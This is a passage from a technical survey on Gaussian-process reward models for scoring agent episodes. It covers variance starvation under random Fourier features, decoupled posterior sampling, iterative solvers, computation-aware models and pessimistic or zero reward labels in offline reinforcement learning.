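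| Dissimilar labels | Share of signal variance kept | Reported standard deviation | Typical size of the far mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 200,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Exact model, any number | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two hundred dissimilar episode labels use up about 182 of the 2,000 directions and leave 0.91 of the variance, so the model's uncertainty far from the labels is still high. In the row with 200,000 labels, step labels use all the directions evenly. Each eigenvalue is then about 100, and the share of variance left is $0.1/100.1$, or about 0.001. The model's standard deviation for the reward of an episode far from the labels is therefore 0.03, but the true standard deviation is still 1, so the typical error is about 30 times larger than predicted.

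The last column shows a second failure. An exact model's mean returns to zero far from the labels, but the cosines extend the fit near the labels into the rest of the feature space. The far mean is largest when the number of labels is close to the number of features. With 2,000 labels, some far episodes would get a predicted reward of 2 or 3, which is four to six reported standard deviations above the prior mean, without any evidence. An agent trained on these scores would learn to produce those episodes.

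Real step labels remove less variance than the table suggests because many of them are similar. If the agent repeats itself so much that 200,000 step labels have an effective dimension of 300, 2,000 features keep 0.85 of the variance on average. With episode totals, 200 labels constrain at most 200 directions, so the same features keep at least 0.90 on average.

A user can check a fitted model against this estimate without any far episodes. The average share of the prior variance kept at far episodes is $\sigma_n^2\,\mathrm{tr}(B^{-1})/D$, and the typical size of the posterior mean there is $\sigma_f\lVert\hat w\rVert/\sqrt D$, where $\hat w = B^{-1}\Phi^\top y$ holds the fitted weights. Computing both from the factor of $B$ takes a few seconds at most. The share should be close to 1, and the mean should be small compared with $\sigma_f$.

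### Experiments that show the loss

Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2018) named the problem variance starvation in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*. They worked on Bayesian optimization, in which a program uses a model's predictions and variances to choose its next experiment. They drew a function of one variable from a Gaussian process, sampled it between −10 and 0.5, and fitted a model with 1,000 Fourier features. With 100 observations the error bars were reasonable. With 1,000 they were worse, and with 5,000 they were very small compared with the predicted mean. An exact Gaussian process fitted to the same 5,000 observations did not have this problem.

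The loss can start before the labels outnumber the features. In *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020) fitted a model with 2,000 features to 4 observations and then to 1,000. With 1,000 observations, still only half the number of features, the predictions away from the data were visibly worse. The paper attributes this to the features being cosines, which efficiently represent functions that vary in the same way everywhere, as they do under the prior. After labeling, the model has to be certain in one region and uncertain in another, which cosines represent badly.

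Antorán Cabiscol's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), shows this loss of variance with 500 features and 5,000 closely packed labels. Away from the labels, the mean is arbitrary and the variance is too low. Antorán Cabiscol advises against using random features for the posterior, because a good approximation often needs far more features than labels.

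It also attributes the loss to largely redundant labels using up the features' degrees of freedom. The estimate above suggests that redundancy alone would not use them up. For example, 5,000 labels spread evenly over ten length scales of a single input, with a noise variance of 0.01, have an effective dimension of only about 20, so a model with 500 features would keep 96 percent of the signal variance at remote inputs.

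The mean probably accounts for part of the effect in plots with one input variable, though this explanation is a conjecture. Wang and colleagues define variance starvation as a variance that is too small relative to the scale of the mean, and the mean can fail well before the labels use up the features. Dense labels reveal fine detail, some of it at frequencies higher than any in the random draw. A regression can fit that detail only by giving large weights to cosines that nearly cancel one another among the labels. Outside the labeled region the cosines stop canceling, and the mean swings widely.

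*Variational Fourier Features for Gaussian Processes* (Hensman, Durrande and Solin, 2016) describes an experiment that removed several segments from a time series of the sun's brightness and fitted the rest with 500 random frequencies. In the gaps, the error bars were large, as in the exact model, but the mean was wrong, and the fit put too much weight on high frequencies. If the gaps were behavior that no expert had scored, the error bars would still have shown that the model's predictions there were uncertain.

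Li, Balakirsky and Mak (2023), in *Trigonometric Quadrature Fourier Features for Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, ran a similar test on solar data with five segments removed and got the opposite result for the variance. With 300 random features, the 95 percent intervals in the gaps were too narrow to cover enough of the removed data. The two experiments used different kernels and numbers of features, and both fitted the kernel settings to the data, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. A few hundred random features may or may not keep the variance high enough far from the labels, even on nearly the same problem.

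Li and colleagues also compared several kinds of Fourier feature on a function of one variable. They trained on 5,000 points between 0 and 1 and predicted between −1 and 1, so half of the range had no data. All the methods used the kernel settings of an exact Gaussian process fitted to the same points, so differences in the settings cannot explain the results. Random features severely underestimated the variance where there was no data, as did Gauss–Hermite features, which choose their frequencies by a fixed numerical rule instead of at random.

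### Remedies

By the estimate above, keeping 90 percent of the variance at far episodes takes ten features for every effective dimension. This is practical when the effective dimension is modest, but an effective dimension of 1,000 requires 10,000 features. The resulting matrix takes up 800 MB and about 20 seconds to form from 200,000 step labels, and computing the variances for every step in the pool then takes nearly three hours. With 2,000 inducing points, the same pass takes about seven minutes, and the variance at far episodes stays close to the signal variance if the model includes the variance that the inducing points don't explain.

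If all 200,000 step labels were dissimilar, the model would need two million features. Its matrix would fill 32 TB, a hundred times as much as the exact kernel matrix, so the exact model would take less computation. Sutherland and Schneider reach a similar conclusion about the mean. $D$ has to grow in proportion to $n$, ignoring logarithms, for the approximation error to shrink as fast as the learning error while labels accumulate.

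Wang and colleagues divide the input space at random into regions and fit a separate model to each, so that every model has more features than observations. They present this as a way to alleviate variance starvation, not to eliminate it. The local models use overlapping grids instead of Fourier features, and each feature is active only inside one grid cell. A labeled point therefore gives no direct information about the weights of cells that don't contain it.

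Independent draws sometimes produce nearly parallel frequencies, which duplicate each other's information. Drawing the frequencies at right angles to one another lowers the kernel error for the same $D$. It should not change the share of variance kept at far episodes, because the estimate of that share requires only that the cosines be uncorrelated over a wide region, and orthogonal frequencies meet that condition too. Once there are enough labels to determine the feature weights, orthogonal draws cannot restore the high variance that would mark an episode as far from the labels.

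**Optimized frequencies.** One can also train the frequencies along with the kernel settings, so that fewer are needed. On the solar data, Hensman and colleagues found that this overfitted more severely than using random frequencies. Around 1630, none of the removed data fell within the model's 95 percent intervals. Training the frequencies therefore makes the problem worse for a reward model, which has to be reliable in such gaps.

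**Quadrature features.** The kernel is an integral over frequencies, so quadrature can replace the random draw. For smooth problems with one or two inputs, this converges much faster than random sampling. On the solar data, Li and colleagues' cosine-based rule needed only 70 features to give predictions that looked identical to the exact model's, including in the gaps. Older quadrature rules did worse. Gauss–Hermite features performed poorly with short length scales, and Gauss–Legendre features were also overconfident in the gaps.

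The choice of rule matters because the older rules approximate a cosine with polynomials, which works less well the faster the cosine oscillates. It oscillates faster as two inputs move apart or the length scale shrinks, so the error is largest for distant pairs, which determine whether the model assigns high variance to an episode far from the labels. On a two-variable test function with 20,000 labels, none of the methods matched the exact model at the shortest length scale, although the cosine-based rule came closest.

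The number of quadrature points also grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an episode. Under Li and colleagues' rule, a setting that needs 5 points for one feature needs 500 for three features, 500,000 for six and $5 \times 10^{99}$ for a hundred. An expert's scorer could use quadrature if two or three measurements described an episode adequately, but quadrature is infeasible with an embedding of a transcript. The typical error of random features at a pair of distant episodes is the same in any number of dimensions.

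Hensman and colleagues' variational Fourier features keep the cosines and sines but use them to define the inducing variables. Each inducing variable measures how strongly a particular sine or cosine wave is present in the reward function over a finite interval, instead of being the reward at a chosen input. The rest of the method is the variational approximation of Titsias, so the predictive variance still contains the prior variance that the waves do not account for. The model does not become a finite sum of cosines, and labels cannot use up its variance at episodes far from them.

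On the solar data, 50 variational frequencies gave nearly the same error bars in the gaps as the exact model, and the small differences vanished at 100. In a separate test with the roughest Matérn kernel, 100 variational features matched the exact model to numerical precision, while 500 random frequencies could not reproduce it. That kernel is hard to approximate by random sampling because much of its weight lies at very high frequencies. Hensman and colleagues note that the difference between the two methods is smaller for smoother kernels.

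The user has to choose the interval. If it ends too close to the data, predictions are distorted near its edges, and if it is too wide, the model needs more frequencies. The user can check a choice with the variational lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, which stays low when the interval or the number of frequencies is wrong.

The main obstacle is having many input features. If the kernel is a product over features, the number of waves grows exponentially with the number of features, as with quadrature. The alternative is an additive kernel, which makes the reward a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. With this kernel, Hensman and colleagues fitted 5.93 million flight records with eight inputs in under five minutes on a laptop. An SVGP with a squared exponential kernel took about five hours on a cluster and predicted the delays slightly better. Its squared error was 0.79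 times the variance of the delays, compared with 0.83 for the additive model.

An additive kernel weakens the warning in a way that the flight data cannot show. Suppose the expert has scored a gentle slow grasp, a hard slow grasp and a gentle fast grasp, and the agent now tries a hard fast one. Under an additive model of force and speed, the reward of the new grasp equals the hard slow reward plus the gentle fast reward minus the gentle slow one. With a noise variance of 0.1, the predictive variance of that reward is at most 0.3, or at most 0.03 if the expert scored each of the three grasps ten times. The model would be confident about a combination nobody has scored, even though a hard fast grasp might break the box. A kernel that multiplies a force term by a speed term would keep most of the prior variance if the two forces were several length scales apart and the two speeds were too.

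Wilson and colleagues observe that cosines represent the prior well but have trouble representing the effect of the labels. They therefore use random features only to draw functions from the prior, and apply the labels through a separate correction built from kernel functions, which fade with distance.

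## Sampling reward functions for the whole unlabeled pool

A predictive variance describes the uncertainty in one episode's reward, but many decisions about the pool depend on several rewards at once, so the correlations between the errors matter as much as their sizes. One way to account for these correlations is to draw complete reward functions that agree with the expert's scores, rate the whole pool under each one, and see how much the decision changes from draw to draw.

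### When separate variances mislead

Suppose P and Q are two nearly identical episodes of a kind the expert has never scored. The signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the kernel value between P and Q is 0.99. The model predicts a reward of 0 for both, with a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who has only these separate predictions has to treat the two errors as independent, and gets the following quantities wrong:

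| Quantity | Independent errors | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference between the rewards | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of the average reward | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Variance at Q after the expert scores P | 1 | 0.11 |

For an average over the whole pool, the mistake can be a factor of several hundred. Correlation can also reduce uncertainty when comparing policies. If a shared misjudgment raises the predicted rewards of two policies equally, it cancels in the difference between their averages, so it may be clear which policy is better even though both averages are uncertain.

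The last row matters when choosing a batch of episodes for the expert to score. A rule that picks the two highest variances could pick P and Q, and the second score would add almost no information. An unrelated episode with a variance of 0.9 would be a much better second choice.

The chance that an episode is in the top 1 percent depends on every other reward in the pool. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 episodes are near copies of P, and the other 99,000 have well-known rewards, all below 1. The copies have nearly equal rewards in any one draw, so in 16 percent of draws all 1,000 are above 1 and make up the whole top 1 percent, and in the rest none are above 1. If their errors were independent, about 160 copies would be above 1 in every draw. Someone training an agent on the top 1 percent would want to know about the 16 percent chance that the copies fill it, and separate variances don't show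 this.

Some decisions don't need correlations. Nguyen and colleagues divide a budget of attempts among training prompts by minimizing a sum with one term per prompt. Their Gaussian process covers all the prompts jointly, through a kernel matrix that took 10.7 seconds to compute, but the allocation uses only the predicted means.

### Matheron's rule

The direct way to draw correlated rewards is to compute a Cholesky factor of the pool's posterior covariance matrix, multiply it by a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and add the predicted means. This takes time proportional to $n^3 + N^3$ for $n$ labels and $N$ pool episodes (Lin, 2025, *Scalable Gaussian Processes*). The matrix takes 3.2 GB for 20,000 pool episodes and 80 GB for 100,000. Factorizing it takes about three seconds at the smaller size, so the direct method is the right choice there.

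Matheron's rule, which comes from geostatistics in the 1970s, reverses the order of the work. As *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) describes it, the rule samples before conditioning on the data instead of after. It draws a reward function $f$ from the prior, ignoring the expert, and then corrects it:

$$f_{\text{post}}(x) = f(x) + k_x^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,(y - f_X - \varepsilon).$$

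Here $k_x$ is the vector of kernel values between $x$ and the labeled episodes, $f_X$ is the vector of the prior draw's values at those episodes, and $\varepsilon$ is simulated label noise. The sum $f_X + \varepsilon$ simulates the scores the expert would give if the prior draw were the true reward.

For example, suppose the expert has given a single episode a score of 1, and a pool episode has a kernel value of 0.5 with it. The prior draw is −0.8 at the labeled episode and 0.3 at the pool episode, and the simulated noise is 0.1. The simulated score is then −0.7, so the residual is 1.7. The correction at the pool episode is $0.5 \times 1.7/1.1 = 0.77$, which raises its reward from 0.3 to 1.07. Over many draws, the pool episode's reward has a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 0.77, matching the ordinary formulas.

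Matheron's rule works because any prior draw is the sum of the best prediction of $f(x)$ from the simulated scores and that prediction's error. For Gaussian variables, the error is independent of the scores, so learning the real scores does not change its distribution. The rule keeps the error and recomputes the prediction from the real scores.

The rule alone saves no computation, because drawing an exact prior sample jointly at the labeled and pool episodes requires a larger Cholesky factor than the direct method does.

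### Decoupled sampling, step by step

Wilson and colleagues observed that the cubic cost in the size of the pool comes entirely from the prior draw, since the correction takes time proportional to the number of pool episodes. The decoupled method makes that draw with random features and keeps kernel functions for the correction:

1. Draw $D$ random frequencies and a vector $w$ of $D$ independent standard Gaussian weights. The prior draw is $f(x) = \varphi(x)^\top w$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the vector of random features.
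2. Evaluate the draw at the labeled episodes, add simulated noise, and subtract the result from the expert's scores to get the residuals.
3. Solve $(K + \sigma_n^2 I)\,v = y - f_X - \varepsilon$ with the exact kernel matrix.
4. Score every pool episode with $\varphi(x)^\top w + \sum_i v_i\,k(x,x_i)$.

With inducing points, step 2 draws their rewards $u$ from the fitted distribution $q(u)$ and subtracts $f_Z$, the prior draw's values at those points. Step 3 becomes $v = K_{uu}^{-1}(u - f_Z)$, and the sum in step 4 runs over the inducing points. This version also handles pass-or-fail labels and comparisons, because the SVGP has already summarized them in a Gaussian $q(u)$.

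With 200 labels and 2,000 features, the pool of 100,000 episodes needs $2 \times 10^8$ cosines and $2 \times 10^7$ kernel values, which take less than 0.1 seconds on the machine assumed earlier. Each draw takes about $2.2 \times 10^8$ multiplications. A thousand draws take about 0.3 seconds in all, compared with five to six minutes for the direct method's factorization alone. A program can process the pool in pieces, so ten times as many episodes take ten times as long but need no more working memory.

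If the expert scores only episode totals, sampling requires each pool episode's summed feature vector and summed kernel values with the inducing points. With 1,000 inducing points, computing both for the pool takes about 90 seconds. Each further draw of a reward function takes 3,000 multiplications per episode.

A far episode keeps its prior-sized spread because the kernel values in step 4 are close to zero there, so the correction nearly vanishes. The draw is then approximately $\varphi(x)^\top w$, where the weights do not depend on the labels. Its variance is the signal variance, apart from the small error of random-phase features, so the draws do not suffer from variance starvation.

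The cosines average to zero over many decoupled draws, so the average of the draws is the exact model's mean, or the sparse model's mean if the method uses inducing points. Predicted rewards therefore also return to zero far from the labels, unlike with random features alone.

The remaining error is in the correlations. With one fixed set of 2,000 frequencies, the correlation between two episodes that are far apart is typically off by 0.022. Drawing new frequencies for each reward function gives the draws, taken together, the exact covariance, because the random-feature covariance is correct on average over frequencies and the posterior covariance is a linear function of the prior covariance. This remedy is derived here, not taken from published work. Redrawing the frequencies raises the time for a thousand draws to about a minute. The draws are then not exactly Gaussian, but with 2,000 features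 the difference is small.

A sampled reward function is defined for any input, so it can score episodes that did not exist when it was drawn. Wilson and colleagues used this to simulate a model neuron, where each step of a simulated path determines the next input. The standard method, which conditions each new step on all earlier ones, took 10 hours, while decoupled sampling took 20 seconds with similar accuracy. An agent could likewise train against one sampled reward function and receive consistent rewards for behavior that is not in the pool.

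### How close the draws come to exact sampling

Wilson and colleagues measured sampling error as the 2-Wasserstein distance between the exact posterior and 100,000 draws at 1,024 random test points. This distance combines the errors in the mean and the covariance. They repeated each test 64 times and varied the number of labels. The decoupled method used 1,024, 4,096 or 16,384 cosines plus one kernel function per label. The method with random features alone used an extra cosine for each label instead, so both methods had the same total number of functions.

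The error of random features alone grew as the number of labels increased relative to the number of features. It grew faster with more input dimensions, where random test points lie farther from the data. The decoupled method's error stayed level or fell. Far from the labels it was constant, because only the error of the random-feature prior remains there. These tests used exact Gaussian processes with known kernel settings, so they measure only sampling error. The accompanying theorem bounds the decoupled method's error by the sparse model's error plus a term for the approximate prior. For the covariance, the second term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt D$, but its constant grows with the number of inducing points and becomes very large when two of them nearly coincide. The theorem is therefore impractical for choosing $D$.

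LOVE, another fast sampling method, relies on labels or inducing points on a regular grid. In a further comparison, its error fell as the grid filled in but stayed above the decoupled method's for the same number of labels.

The sampling error also affected decisions. Thompson sampling draws a function from the posterior and tries the input that is best under that function. With random features alone, its performance collapsed once there were many labels relative to the number of features, and it often did worse than simpler alternatives. Decoupled sampling matched or beat the competing methods in every case shown.

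### Replacing the factorization when there are many labels

Step 3 factors the kernel matrix over the labels, which becomes impractical at the 200,000 labels an automated judge can produce. However, each draw needs only the solution $v$ of one linear system. Lin points out that this holds for any pool size, whereas the ordinary formulas need one system per pool episode.

Let $A = K + \sigma_n^2 I$ and let $b$ be the residuals. The solution of $Av = b$ minimizes $\tfrac12 v^\top A v - v^\top b$, whose gradient is $Av - b$. Conjugate gradients finds it by repeatedly multiplying $A$ by a vector and choosing search directions that do not undo earlier progress. The program doesn't have to store $A$, because it can compute kernel values as needed. With 200,000 labels, one iteration for a hundred draws at once takes about 16 seconds and uses under 1 GB of memory, so 100 iterations take about 27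 minutes.

In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients finishes in at most $n$ iterations. In practice, the number of iterations depends on the condition number of $A$, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. This ratio is large when many labeled episodes are similar and the noise is small, and rounding errors then slow the method further.

Stochastic gradient descent takes less time per step but needs many more steps. Lin estimates the gradient from a random batch of labels, plus random features for the term involving $\sigma_n^2$. A batch of 500 out of 200,000 labels takes 0.03 seconds. Simulated noise in the scores makes these gradients erratic, so Lin moves the noise from the data-fitting term into the $\sigma_n^2$ term, which leaves the solution unchanged. The random features affect only the path to the solution, so they cannot cause variance starvation once the solver has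 converged.

Lin compared conjugate gradients, stochastic gradient descent and an SVGP on 10,000 labels of a one-variable function, giving each method ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. When the labels crowded around one point, conjugate gradients did not converge, stochastic gradient descent converged everywhere except at the edges of the data, and the SVGP summarized the labels with only 20 inducing points. When the labels lay on a wide, regular grid, both iterative solvers recovered the exact answer, but 1,024 inducing points were not enough for the SVGP. Inducing points therefore suit step labels from a few episodes, which resemble the crowded case, while an iterative solver is better for a large, varied set of scored episodes, which resembles the grid.

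Solvers can also reuse earlier solutions. When training changes the kernel settings slightly, Lin starts each solve from the previous solution and reuses the solutions to draw samples. Together these changes made solving to convergence up to 72 times faster, and Lin reports that the bias from reusing solutions was negligible. Antorán Cabiscol applied stochastic gradient sampling to a linear approximation of an image classifier with 25 million weights and 1.2 million training images. Uncertainty estimates can therefore use a large neural network's own features as well as a fixed kernel, but this result does not show that they are accurate far from the training images.

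### What an unfinished solve does to the variance

People often stop the solver early in large problems. If the unfinished solve applies a fixed linear rule to the scores, as gradient descent from zero with preset steps does, stopping early can only increase the spread of the draws. The argument for this is again original and uses Matheron's rule. The spread at an episode is the typical error from predicting the prior draw there using its own simulated scores, and the exact solution gives the smallest error of any linear prediction. The argument doesn't cover conjugate gradients, because its steps depend on the scores.

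With one label, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the exact variance at the labeled episode is 0.09. If the solver stops halfway to the solution, the variance of the draws is 0.32, and the predicted reward for a score of 1 is 0.45 instead of 0.91. The larger variance is correct for the less accurate prediction, as long as the solver treats the real and simulated scores alike.

Stopping the solve early causes the largest errors at rare labels because gradient descent fits patterns shared by many labels first. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of $A$ is 10,000, the step size is 1/10,000, and the expert has scored one dropped box that resembles nothing else. After 1,000 steps the variance at that episode is still 0.82, when it should be 0.09. The scorer would keep sending dropped boxes to the expert even though one already has a label. At an episode far from every label, the kernel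 values are close to zero, so an unfinished solve hardly changes the variance. Lin found that unconverged stochastic gradient descent was accurate both where labels are plentiful and far from all of them, so errors are most likely at the edge of the labeled region.

### Computation-aware Gaussian processes

*Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (2022) introduced a class of methods that count unfinished computation as uncertainty. A later paper, *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024), replaces the inverse of $A$ with

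$$C = S\,(S^\top A S)^{-1}S^\top,$$

where each of the $i$ columns of $S$ defines a weighted sum of the scores. The variance is $k(x,x) - k_x^\top C k_x$, which is the exact variance for an expert who had reported only those $i$ sums. Throwing away information cannot reduce uncertainty, so with fixed kernel settings the variance is never below the exact one. It falls toward the exact variance as the number of sums grows.

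Inducing-point methods lack this guarantee. In the earlier example with 100 scored copies of episode B, one inducing point at the unscored episode A gave a variance of 0.004 at A, while the exact variance is 0.75. A computation-aware model gives 0.77 if it uses the score of one copy and 0.75 if it uses the sum of all 100 scores.

However, the variance can be far too high. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (2024) reports that when conjugate gradients supply the weighted sums, the predictions are typically much closer to the truth than their variance suggests. A scorer that uses this variance would not miss an episode far from the labeled data because of the approximation, but it might waste the expert's time on familiar ones. Like the guarantees for inducing points, this guarantee does not protect against a wrong length scale.

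*Affine Tracing* (2026) notes that efficient use of these models assumes the user needs only a small summary, such as predictions on a small test set. Matheron's rule avoids this restriction. If $C$ replaces the inverse of $A$ in the rule, and $S$ stays the same for every draw, the draws have exactly the computation-aware mean and covariance. With 200,000 labels and one vector per episode, computing the kernel values for a pool of 100,000 episodes takes six seconds.

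Fitting takes far longer, since the time for $i$ sums of $n$ scores grows as $n^2 i$. With 1,000 sums of 200,000 scores, the arithmetic takes 40 seconds if the kernel matrix fits in memory, and more than three hours if the program has to recompute the matrix for each sum. Forming the main matrix for 1,000 inducing points takes 0.2 seconds.

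## Turning scores and variances into reward labels and expert queries

The models described so far produce a predicted reward and a variance for every episode in the pool. Training needs one reward label per episode or step, so the user has to decide how to use the variance to adjust that label or to choose what the expert scores next.

The user can handle an unlabeled episode in four ways. The simplest is to take the predicted mean as its reward and ignore the variance. A pessimistic label is more cautious and lowers the mean by a multiple of the predictive standard deviation. The user can also drop the episode from the training data, or send it to the expert or to a language-model judge acting as the expert. The expert can score only a tiny part of the pool, so nearly all episodes need one of the other three treatments.

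Most research on this choice comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed record of past episodes. Using the mean works near labeled episodes but is risky elsewhere, because the learning algorithm optimizes for high predicted rewards, including overestimates. Suppose 1,000 episodes far from any labeled ones all have a true reward of zero, and the model's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.35, the typical size of the far mean with 2,000 random features and 20,000 dissimilar labels. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will be about 1.1.

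### Pessimistic labels

Hu, Yang, Zhao and Zhang proposed a pessimistic rule called Provable Data Sharing in 2023. It assumes that the reward of a step is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\varphi(x)$. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, estimates the weights $\hat\theta$ from the $n$ labeled steps. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva restate the rule for the unlabeled steps in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*:

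$$\tilde r(x)=\max\{\varphi(x)^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\,\sigma(x),\;0\},\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\varphi(x)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\varphi(x)},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(x_i)\varphi(x_i)^\top.$$

If $\lambda$ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance of the weights, $\sigma(x)$ is the Gaussian process's predictive standard deviation divided by the noise standard deviation $\sigma_n$. The confidence multiplier is

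$$\alpha=\sqrt\lambda\,S_r+\sigma_n\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)+d\,\ln(1+n/\lambda)},$$

where $S_r$ is an upper limit on the length of the true weight vector and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The multiplier therefore grows with the label noise, the number of features and, slowly, the number of labels. If the reward really is linear in the features, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the label is never above the true reward at any step, and never more than $2\alpha\sigma(x)$ below it. After labeling, an offline learning algorithm that is itself pessimistic about long-run value trains the policy.

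Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of features with a kernel, so the penalty is a multiple of an exact Gaussian process's standard deviation. In the multiplier, the maximum information gain replaces the term with $d$. This gain is half the largest value of $\ln\lvert I+K/\nu\rvert$ over any choice of $n$ inputs, where $\nu$ is the regression penalty. For the squared exponential kernel, the multiplier grows only with a power of the logarithm of $n$. For the rougher Matérn kernels, the paper's bound grows with a power of $n$.

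These multipliers are large. The following estimate is original arithmetic for the running case, using the scored episodes' own kernel matrix $K$ in place of the worst possible one. Measured in predictive standard deviations, the multiplier is a bound on the size of the reward function plus

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)+\ln\lvert I+K/\sigma_n^2\rvert}.$$

With a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, this square root is 7.7 if the 200 scored episodes form ten groups of 20 near-copies, and 22 if all 200 are dissimilar. Scoring more varied episodes lowers the variance over more of the pool but also raises the multiplier. With a multiplier of 7.7, an episode with a mean of 0.7 keeps a positive label only if its standard deviation is below 0.09, which takes about a dozen scores of near-copies. A single score leaves a standard deviation of 0.30.

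So a user who took the multiplier from the theory would label almost the whole pool zero. Lai and colleagues note that their rule reduces to labeling everything zero when labels are scarce or when the unlabeled data differ strongly from the labeled data.

The experiments are small. On CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the squared exponential kernel generally gave higher returns than linear, quadratic or cubic features when there were at most 500 unlabeled episodes. The advantage was larger below 100. These tests measure the quality of the final policy and don't show whether the variance was high where it should have been.

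Clipping reward labels at zero assumes that zero is the lowest possible reward. Many Gaussian process users subtract the average score before fitting, so zero then corresponds to an average episode. Suppose an expert scores from 0 to 10, the average is 6 and the signal standard deviation is 2. An episode far from the scored ones has a predicted score of 6, and with a multiplier of 1 its label is 4. If the expert gave failed attempts a 1, the agent would learn to prefer unexplored behavior to failure without evidence that it is better. Bringing the label down to zero takes a multiplier of 3. Anyone who centers the scores therefore has to clip at the lowest score on the original scale, and should check which label a far episode receives.

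Penalizing the uncertainty of every step can lower an episode's total reward much more than penalizing the uncertainty of the total. If each of 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of $s$, subtracting one standard deviation from each step lowers the total by $1{,}000s$. The standard deviation of the total is also $1{,}000s$ if all the errors are the same, but only about $32s$ if they are independent. Someone who needs one label per episode should use the variance of the total.

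### Labeling everything zero

Zero labels worked surprisingly well before anyone derived them as a limiting case. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward and trained a policy on the labeled and unlabeled steps together. Their tests included Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot that must reach a goal in a maze. Each task had 10,000 labeled steps from an expert policy and a much larger unlabeled set. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

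| Task and unlabeled data | Labeled steps only | Predicted rewards | All zero | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Hopper, random behavior | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre behavior | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |

AntMaze gives a reward only at the goal, so zero is the correct label for nearly every step, and zero labels unsurprisingly did almost as well as true rewards in the medium maze. The algorithm can also learn where actions lead from the unlabeled steps, whatever their labels. In the last row, even true rewards gave a worse policy than the labeled steps alone, so the mediocre data caused the drop rather than the labels.

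Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results of predicted rewards to overestimation. A label of zero never exceeds the true reward, but a predicted reward can, and the learning algorithm then steers the policy toward the steps where it does. Their reward predictors gave no variance estimate, so these tests compare zero labels with the plain mean and do not cover the pessimistic labels in between.

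Zero labels can also make a policy much worse. With 10,000 labeled steps of mediocre quality and a million unlabeled steps of random behavior on Hopper, the policy trained with zero labels scored 9.9, compared with 28.7 when the unlabeled data was ignored and 38.9 with true rewards. Keeping only the unlabeled steps whose estimated long-run value exceeded a set percentile of the labeled ones raised the score to 33.2. On a simulated door-closing task, the policy trained with zero labels succeeded 12 percent of the time, and the one trained with a reward predictor succeeded 99 percent of the time. Zero labels work best when good behavior already has labels and most of the unlabeled behavior is worse. This is usually not the case when an expert scores 200 episodes of an agent that is still improving, because the best episodes may well be among the unscored ones.

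### A smaller penalty

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by a medical problem with few labels. An implanted brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease records neural signals every second, but a score for the patient's slowness of movement arrives only every 120 seconds. The method lowers the reward labels and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm, with no further penalty on long-run value.

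Zhu and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee for the labels, which allows a much smaller penalty. Provable Data Sharing requires the labels to be below the true rewards at every input at once, while Zhu and colleagues require this only with a chosen probability at each input separately. For a 5 percent chance that a label is too high, a normal approximation gives a multiplier of 1.64 instead of 7.7 or more. An episode with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.30 then keeps a label of 0.21. The multiplier of 1 in the examples below corresponds to a 16 percent chance that a label is too high if the model is right, or about 16,000 labels in a pool of 100,000 episodes.

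In return, the method requires what the paper calls semi-coverage. The labeled data must include everything the best policy would do, and the labeled and unlabeled data together must include everything any policy could do. In the running case, the pool would have to contain every kind of behavior the agent might try. This condition fails if training produces a policy that does something new, which is when the user most needs a warning.

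The paper tests the idea on a small grid of nine squares, where the agent has to reach a corner within two moves. With 120 labeled steps, the pessimistic labels gave clearly higher returns than the same method without a penalty. A version that knew exactly where each move leads did only slightly better, and its advantage shrank as the unlabeled data grew. The benefit of pessimism also shrank as the labeled steps came closer to random exploration, because the labels then cover almost everything and the mean is good enough.

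### What a wrong variance costs

All of these rules assume that the variance is right. The table uses a multiplier of 1 and a minimum reward of zero for four combinations of mean and variance from the running case. The variance of 0.77 comes from a VFE model with no inducing point near the episode, and the variance of 0.001 comes from a model with 2,000 random features after 200,000 labels from dissimilar episodes. The last column is $s^2/(s^2+\sigma_n^2)$, a common weight for choosing expert queries, with a noise variance of 0.1.

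| Episode | Mean | Variance | Pessimistic label | Query weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In labeled territory, exact variance | 0.7 | 0.089 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| In labeled territory, VFE | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Far, correct variance | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.91 |
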